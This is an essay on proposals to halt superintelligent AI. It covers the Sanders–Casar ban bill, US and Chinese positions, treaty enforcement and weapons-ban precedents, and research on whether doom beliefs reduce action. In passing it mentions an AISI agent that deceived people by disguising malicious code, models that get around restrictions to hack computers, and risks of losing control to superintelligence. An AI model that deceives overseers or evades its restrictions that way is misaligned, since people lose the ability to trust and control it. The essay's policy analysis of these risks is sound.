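Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026.

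They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains, or AI that is able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from Sanders's press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban on such systems would be permanent.

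The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI, which its official section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI proposal (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

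Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's Senate office, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could also lose their permission to operate and forfeit property, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled.

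Some employees at AI companies support the bill. One, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026). Others who worry about superintelligence want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban.

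The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again. Casar has talked about a smaller measure for the new Congress. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be "a really important priority" and might attract some Republicans.

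The sponsors had said the full bill should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won November's midterm elections, but President Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### The White House and China

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He had just announced that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he was probably talking about AI in general. But he also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he would presumably see a treaty like MIRI's as one.

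Trump's administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June he signed an order that set up a process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release if they choose to, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Chinese President Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to work with him on a ban. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest deal on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such a deal would be close to the first stage of MIRI's plan, and a government could accept it without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

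China's position is less clear. China dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which involved democracies first agreeing among themselves. But in November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. China's economic planning agency also promised that month to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. None of this commits China to a halt, but it suggests that some Chinese officials would understand the reasons for one.

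### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that it would. Besides superintelligence itself, the sponsors want to outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. They list six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of them. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

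One of the six is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Others include helping to design biological weapons and deceiving people, as the AISI agent did when it disguised its malicious code.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide notes that it would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. The sponsors may intend this, but Schlangen's reading of the list fits its wording better. The sponsors did narrow their main definition. In their early September summary, it covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, which might already describe the best models. In the bill as introduced, the definition requires a system to exceed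 people across most domains.

Congress could make the list more precise by setting a score on a specified test for each trait, but deciding where to set the scores would be harder. In MIRI's view, a law that applied only to systems already better than people at most things would come too late, because such a system might be impossible to stop. If it applied earlier, it would cover some useful systems that have not hurt anyone. MIRI tries to avoid this problem by counting operations, which are easier to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

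### Would a halt need intrusive surveillance?

The limits on chips would hardly affect ordinary people, since few of them own half a million dollars' worth of data-centre equipment. Researchers would have more to fear, because governments would monitor them to learn what they were thinking about and whom they told.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts publications on nuclear weapons. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade people who think AI will stay an ordinary technology, because they see the surveillance as a certain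 harm and the danger from AI as doubtful.

Ideas are also hard to keep secret. In 1979 the American government got a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. The bomb remained hard to build because it needs rare materials. Training an AI system also requires chips, but each improvement in training methods reduces the number needed.

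### Would rivals cheat?

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a belief that would tempt governments to cheat on an agreement to stop. This belief, which they call the dominance doctrine, holds that the first country to build a superintelligence will be able to control it and will use it to disarm everyone else easily. The extinction doctrine holds that the country that builds it will lose control along with everyone else.

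Suppose a government values dominating the world at 1, the present state of affairs at 0, and losing control at −*L*. If it thinks it has a chance *p* of controlling a superintelligence it builds in secret, cheating is worthwhile only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If losing control seems as bad as domination seems good, a government would need to be more than 50% sure of success for cheating to seem worthwhile. If losing control seems nine times as bad, it would need to be more than 90% sure. The chance of being caught makes cheating less attractive. But a government that suspects its rival of cheating may think it has to choose between winning the race and losing it. Inspections are meant to remove that suspicion.

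So governments need not trust each other for the treaty to work, but they must fear the same danger. If Trump is right that whoever wins the race simply wins, breaking the treaty makes sense. Scher and colleagues think leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the danger. That may be optimistic, since leaders who understood nuclear weapons kept building them for decades.

Inspectors also need enough time to act. The proposal lets countries keep their data centres, so a country that left the treaty could start a forbidden training run the same day. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay such a run by perhaps a decade, but everyone would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on strong verification.

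### Better algorithms and open-weight models

Stopping research is the least certain part of the plan. Scher and colleagues worry less about steady improvement than about a sudden discovery known only to one laboratory. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that the limits on chips would not matter.

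AI could also make the discoveries itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that take over AI research and improve the software without waiting for more chips, which could make progress very fast. MIRI therefore wants the halt to begin before AI can do this work, and METR's November finding about Anthropic's models suggests that governments may not have long.

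Open-weight models pose a different problem. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the real frontier is larger.

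These gaps are a strong argument against stopping alone. In their 2025 proposal, Scher and colleagues expected an American pause to last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, to last a couple of years before somebody else did. Followers would keep going without a leader to learn from, though they might take longer, since some of them train on the leaders' outputs.

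The gaps matter less if a halt covers everyone and comes in time. A group could improve a downloaded model with far less computing power than it took to build. If the first model able to cause a catastrophe were closed, governments might have only a few months before anyone could download an equally capable one. After that, controls on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to police how people use ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to delay a halt.

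### Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and human cloning

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most complete ban of the three. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013 and later used sarin and chlorine against its own people, and Russian operatives have poisoned opponents with nerve agents. Members can demand a challenge inspection like the ones MIRI proposes, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Armies gave up chemical weapons fairly easily because they are clumsy to use in battle and other weapons work better. Superintelligence, by contrast, is a technology that every army might want.

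Nuclear non-proliferation is closer to the AI problem, since nuclear weapons give their owners real power and the materials are hard to make in secret. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is part of the reason, along with American promises to protect allies. The strongest countries would have to give up more under a halt on AI, because the treaty let the five that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

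The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed several times. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Force has not been a reliable substitute. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme. The world has survived these failures because a country that gets the bomb usually doesn't use it. Doomers think a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so the treaty they want would have to fail far less often.

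Human cloning is the best precedent for stopping something before anyone has done it. Scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades later, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Dozens of countries forbid it, though a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding and the United States has no federal ban. Scientists' own disapproval has done much to prevent it, but disapproval does not always stop people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, which most of his colleagues thought unacceptable, and a court sent him to prison.

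Human cloning shows that scientists can leave a possible discovery alone for decades. But cloning a person would be dangerous for the child, earn little money and give a country no advantage over its rivals, whereas companies expect to earn enormous sums from more capable AI. The precedent therefore does not show that scientists would hold back when governments and investors were urging them on.

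None of the three bans had to be perfect to be useful, and an AI treaty might not have to be either, if violations were slow and inspectors usually caught them. It would also need to hold for a long time. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty, so whether a halt is feasible depends partly on how soon researchers can solve alignment.

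### Ruling out both remedies

If someone thinks that nobody will make a superintelligence safe, that nobody could contain one, and that no halt can last, then they believe the harm can't be prevented, whether or not they call themselves a doomer. The exception is someone who expects AI to stop improving by itself. MIRI's researchers avoid this conclusion only because they think a halt is possible.

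The claim that no halt can hold could mean that governments are unable to enforce one or that they won't choose to. The first is hard to defend, because controls on chips, inspections and sanctions make enforcement possible for now. The second is a forecast about politics, and a person can believe it while still thinking that governments could choose otherwise.

If a ban is unrealistic, anyone who accepts the doomers' technical argument should be more pessimistic, even though the point is usually made as a criticism of doomers. If alignment has a 30% chance of working and a ban has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 35%. With no chance of a ban, it is 70%. An engineer who dismisses a ban is therefore relying entirely on alignment, or on keeping a misaligned system under control.

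## Does believing that harm cannot be prevented make it more likely?

Believing in doom can make it more likely only if the belief leads people to do less, and if their efforts could have helped. Experiments on climate change suggest that people do less when they read that their own actions are useless. Nobody has shown the same for warnings about AI, and many people who think disaster is very likely campaign hard to prevent it. But the closer disaster is to certain, the less anyone can do to prevent it.

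### Pinker's evidence

Amodei says in a parenthesis that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling. Pinker made the argument more fully in *Enlightenment Now*, where he applied it to doomsday warnings of every kind. He asked why people who think humanity is finished would give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cited a survey in which most people who expected their way of life to end within a century wanted to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

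Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in January and February 2013. About a quarter put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. This is how many in each group agreed with four statements:

| Statement | Extinction less than 50% likely (1,571 people) | 50% or more (502 people) |
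|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after our own | 44% | 60% |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 32% | 38% |
| We need to transform our way of life | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a better world | 69% | 65% |

Pinker correctly reports that 52% of people who expected their way of life to end wanted to look after their own, but so did 42% of the other respondents. These gloomier people were just as keen on large changes as the others. Respondents could agree with more than one statement, and at least six in ten of the gloomier people who wanted to look after their own must also have wanted to transform society.

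The survey shows only an association between thinking extinction likely and wanting to turn inwards. People who thought extinction likely also reported more stress in their own lives, which could explain both. They were also more concerned about global problems, which one would not expect of people who had given up. Randle and Eckersley asked about opinions, not actions, and about threats in general, not AI. They also did not ask whether anyone could prevent the disaster, and a person who puts the risk at 50% may still think it is preventable.

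Who people hold responsible for the end of the world may matter more than how likely they think it is. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that, in another survey, people who believed the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. This is also only an association, so it doesn't show that the beliefs led to the support.

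### Experiments on climate change

The psychologists Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum tested fatalism more directly in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (2017). They gave people different information about whether individual actions, such as turning down the heating, affect the climate. People who read that such actions were useless had weaker intentions to save energy. In a further experiment, people given that message reported using more energy a week later. Because the researchers varied the message themselves, this is evidence that the message caused the difference, although they relied on people's own reports of their energy use.

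Frightening messages have had more mixed effects. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message full of bad news raised people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other method. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious screen task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less.

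*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports another randomised trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which showed different advertisements to more than 350,000 Facebook users. Urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage drew the most engagement, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, even though people had said beforehand that they would prefer something gentle. However, clicking on an advertisement takes little effort. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on 1,654 American parents, in which letters imagining their children's future raised empathy but did not consistently change donations or support for climate policy.

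Alarm seems to get people's attention without reliably getting them to do anything hard. The clearest evidence that a message reduced effort comes from Salomon and colleagues, who told people that their actions did not matter, which is different from telling them that the danger is great.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms of AI and measured how willing they then were to act. Of the 11 arguments it tested, the one about extinction came last, according to its account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, gives scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for lost jobs and 14 for extinction. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition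 for AI regulation. Because the group assigned the arguments at random, it can say that some moved people more than others. But the scores only compare the arguments with each other, so extinction's low score doesn't mean that reading about it made anyone less willing to act than before.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest this is because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have lived through. None of these explanations requires people to believe that nothing can be done.

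*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for it. In one part of the study, 97 Americans answered questions about AI, read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and answered again. Afterwards they had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. But this part had no control group, and the questions about testing were different the second time, which might explain the drop in confidence. Hou and colleagues also did not ask what the readers intended to do, and someone who loses confidence in safety tests might either give up or start asking for a ban.

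Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard University talk and discussion about Soares's book. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was reporting on his own event. Still, it shows that people can think the risk is very high and still want to prevent the disaster.

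Warnings do not seem to distract people from other concerns either. In three University of Zurich experiments with more than 10,000 people, headlines about AI catastrophe raised fear of catastrophe but did not make people less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

To test Amodei's claim properly, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning about AI, tell only some of them that nobody can prevent the disaster, and then watch what each group did.

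### What people with a high p(doom) have done

Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a book to persuade people to stop the disaster, and their colleagues drafted a treaty. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three in Britain, persuaded over 100 members of Parliament from several parties to back AI safety measures. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a June 2025 conference that trained about 60 volunteers from around the world, after which the German branch got 150 professors to sign a petition. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

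These campaigns are small. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped one data centre in Pennsylvania. Public interest grew in September after Jacob Coxon's warning, and parents at a school hockey game questioned a New Jersey congressman about AI. Soares said the message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*.

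The campaigners show that a high p(doom) doesn't have to lead to apathy, but they don't show how often it does, because people who have given up would not be among them. Optimism can also lead someone to stop working on AI safety. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in the field after becoming more hopeful about alignment.

A few people may also turn to violence. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had written about extinction from AI and posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. We can't conclude from one case that his beliefs caused it. Attacks like this could also damage the campaigns for a halt.

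### "Somebody will build it anyway"

Amodei himself believes that powerful AI is inevitable, and that belief could be self-fulfilling in a stricter sense. In the middle range of the two-firm game described earlier, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so whatever both expect comes true. A company that tells its staff, investors and government that somebody will build superintelligence anyway makes its rivals more likely to expect a race.

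*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the public by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the opposite case. It argues that the American government could easily stop an AI race if this were its top priority, and that politicians would make it their top priority if enough voters did.

### How much effort is worth

The value of an effort is the change it makes in the probability of disaster, multiplied by what is at stake. A high p(doom) doesn't make this zero. Suppose that a campaign cuts the odds of doom, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a small fraction *ε*. The new probability is

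*p*′ = (1 − *ε*)*p* / (1 − *εp*)

and subtracting this from *p* gives

fall in risk = *εp*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *εp*), or roughly *ε* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The table shows what a 1% cut in the odds would be worth, counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive:

| p(doom) | *p*(1 − *p*) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 million |
| 95% | 0.048 | 3.8 million |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 790,000 |
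| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 80 |

Yudkowsky's log-odds measure in "Death with Dignity" treats reductions in risk as equal if they shift the log-odds by the same amount, but they can save very different numbers of lives. A campaign that shifts the log-odds slightly does about a twenty-fifth as much good when the risk is 99% as when it is 50%. That could still be an excellent use of a life's work. The same shift does as much good at 1% as at 99%, so by this calculation a person who puts the risk at 1% has as much reason to act as one who puts it at 99%.

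The case for trying to prevent harm from AI does weaken when the chance of avoiding it is tiny, and if there is no chance, nothing anyone does can help. If the harm is 99.9999% likely, a campaigner might save more people by buying mosquito nets than by campaigning.

It also matters whether effort shifts the odds by a fixed proportion. Two people who both put the risk at 50% might disagree about whether effort can help, because one thinks the outcome is still open and the other thinks it is already settled, though nobody knows which way. Similarly, someone at 95% might think there is a 90% chance that the situation is hopeless and a 10% chance that humanity has an even chance. Effort helps only in the second case, so a 1% cut in the odds there is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on the table's scale, about half the usual figure for 95%.

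A fatalist thinks that effort cannot change the odds at all, whether their p(doom) is 99% or 50%. Salomon and colleagues' results suggest that this belief, rather than a high p(doom), is the one to worry about.

### Thorstad's argument about later centuries

People who take future generations into account often say that even slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth an enormous amount. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this doesn't follow for someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high. In his simplest model, each century has the same value *v* if humanity survives it, and the same extinction risk *r*.

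1. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same future again. Together these are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.
3. Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving it rises by *f* × *r*.
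4. The gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and removing it completely is worth only one century. If the risk is 20%, lowering it to 19% is worth five years. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* values a reduction of one percentage point at more than ten million years, but it assumes that humanity would have a vast future.

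The usual reply is that the present is a uniquely dangerous period and that the risk will fall once humanity gets through it. Suppose that the risk is 20% in each dangerous century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth:

| How long the danger lasts | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| This century only | 20 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
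| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| For ever | 0.1 centuries |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends fairly soon and the risk then becomes very low. Thorstad doubts there are good reasons to expect both. MIRI's researchers may have a reason, because they think people could eventually learn to build a superintelligence safely, and such a system might then help guard against other dangers. The reply is harder to defend for anyone who expects, as Cappelen and colleagues do, that dangerous new abilities will keep arriving, or who agrees with Yampolskiy that a halt would have to last forever.

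Thorstad's argument hardly affects the case for protecting people who are alive now. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would save an expected 160 million of them, whatever happens in later centuries.
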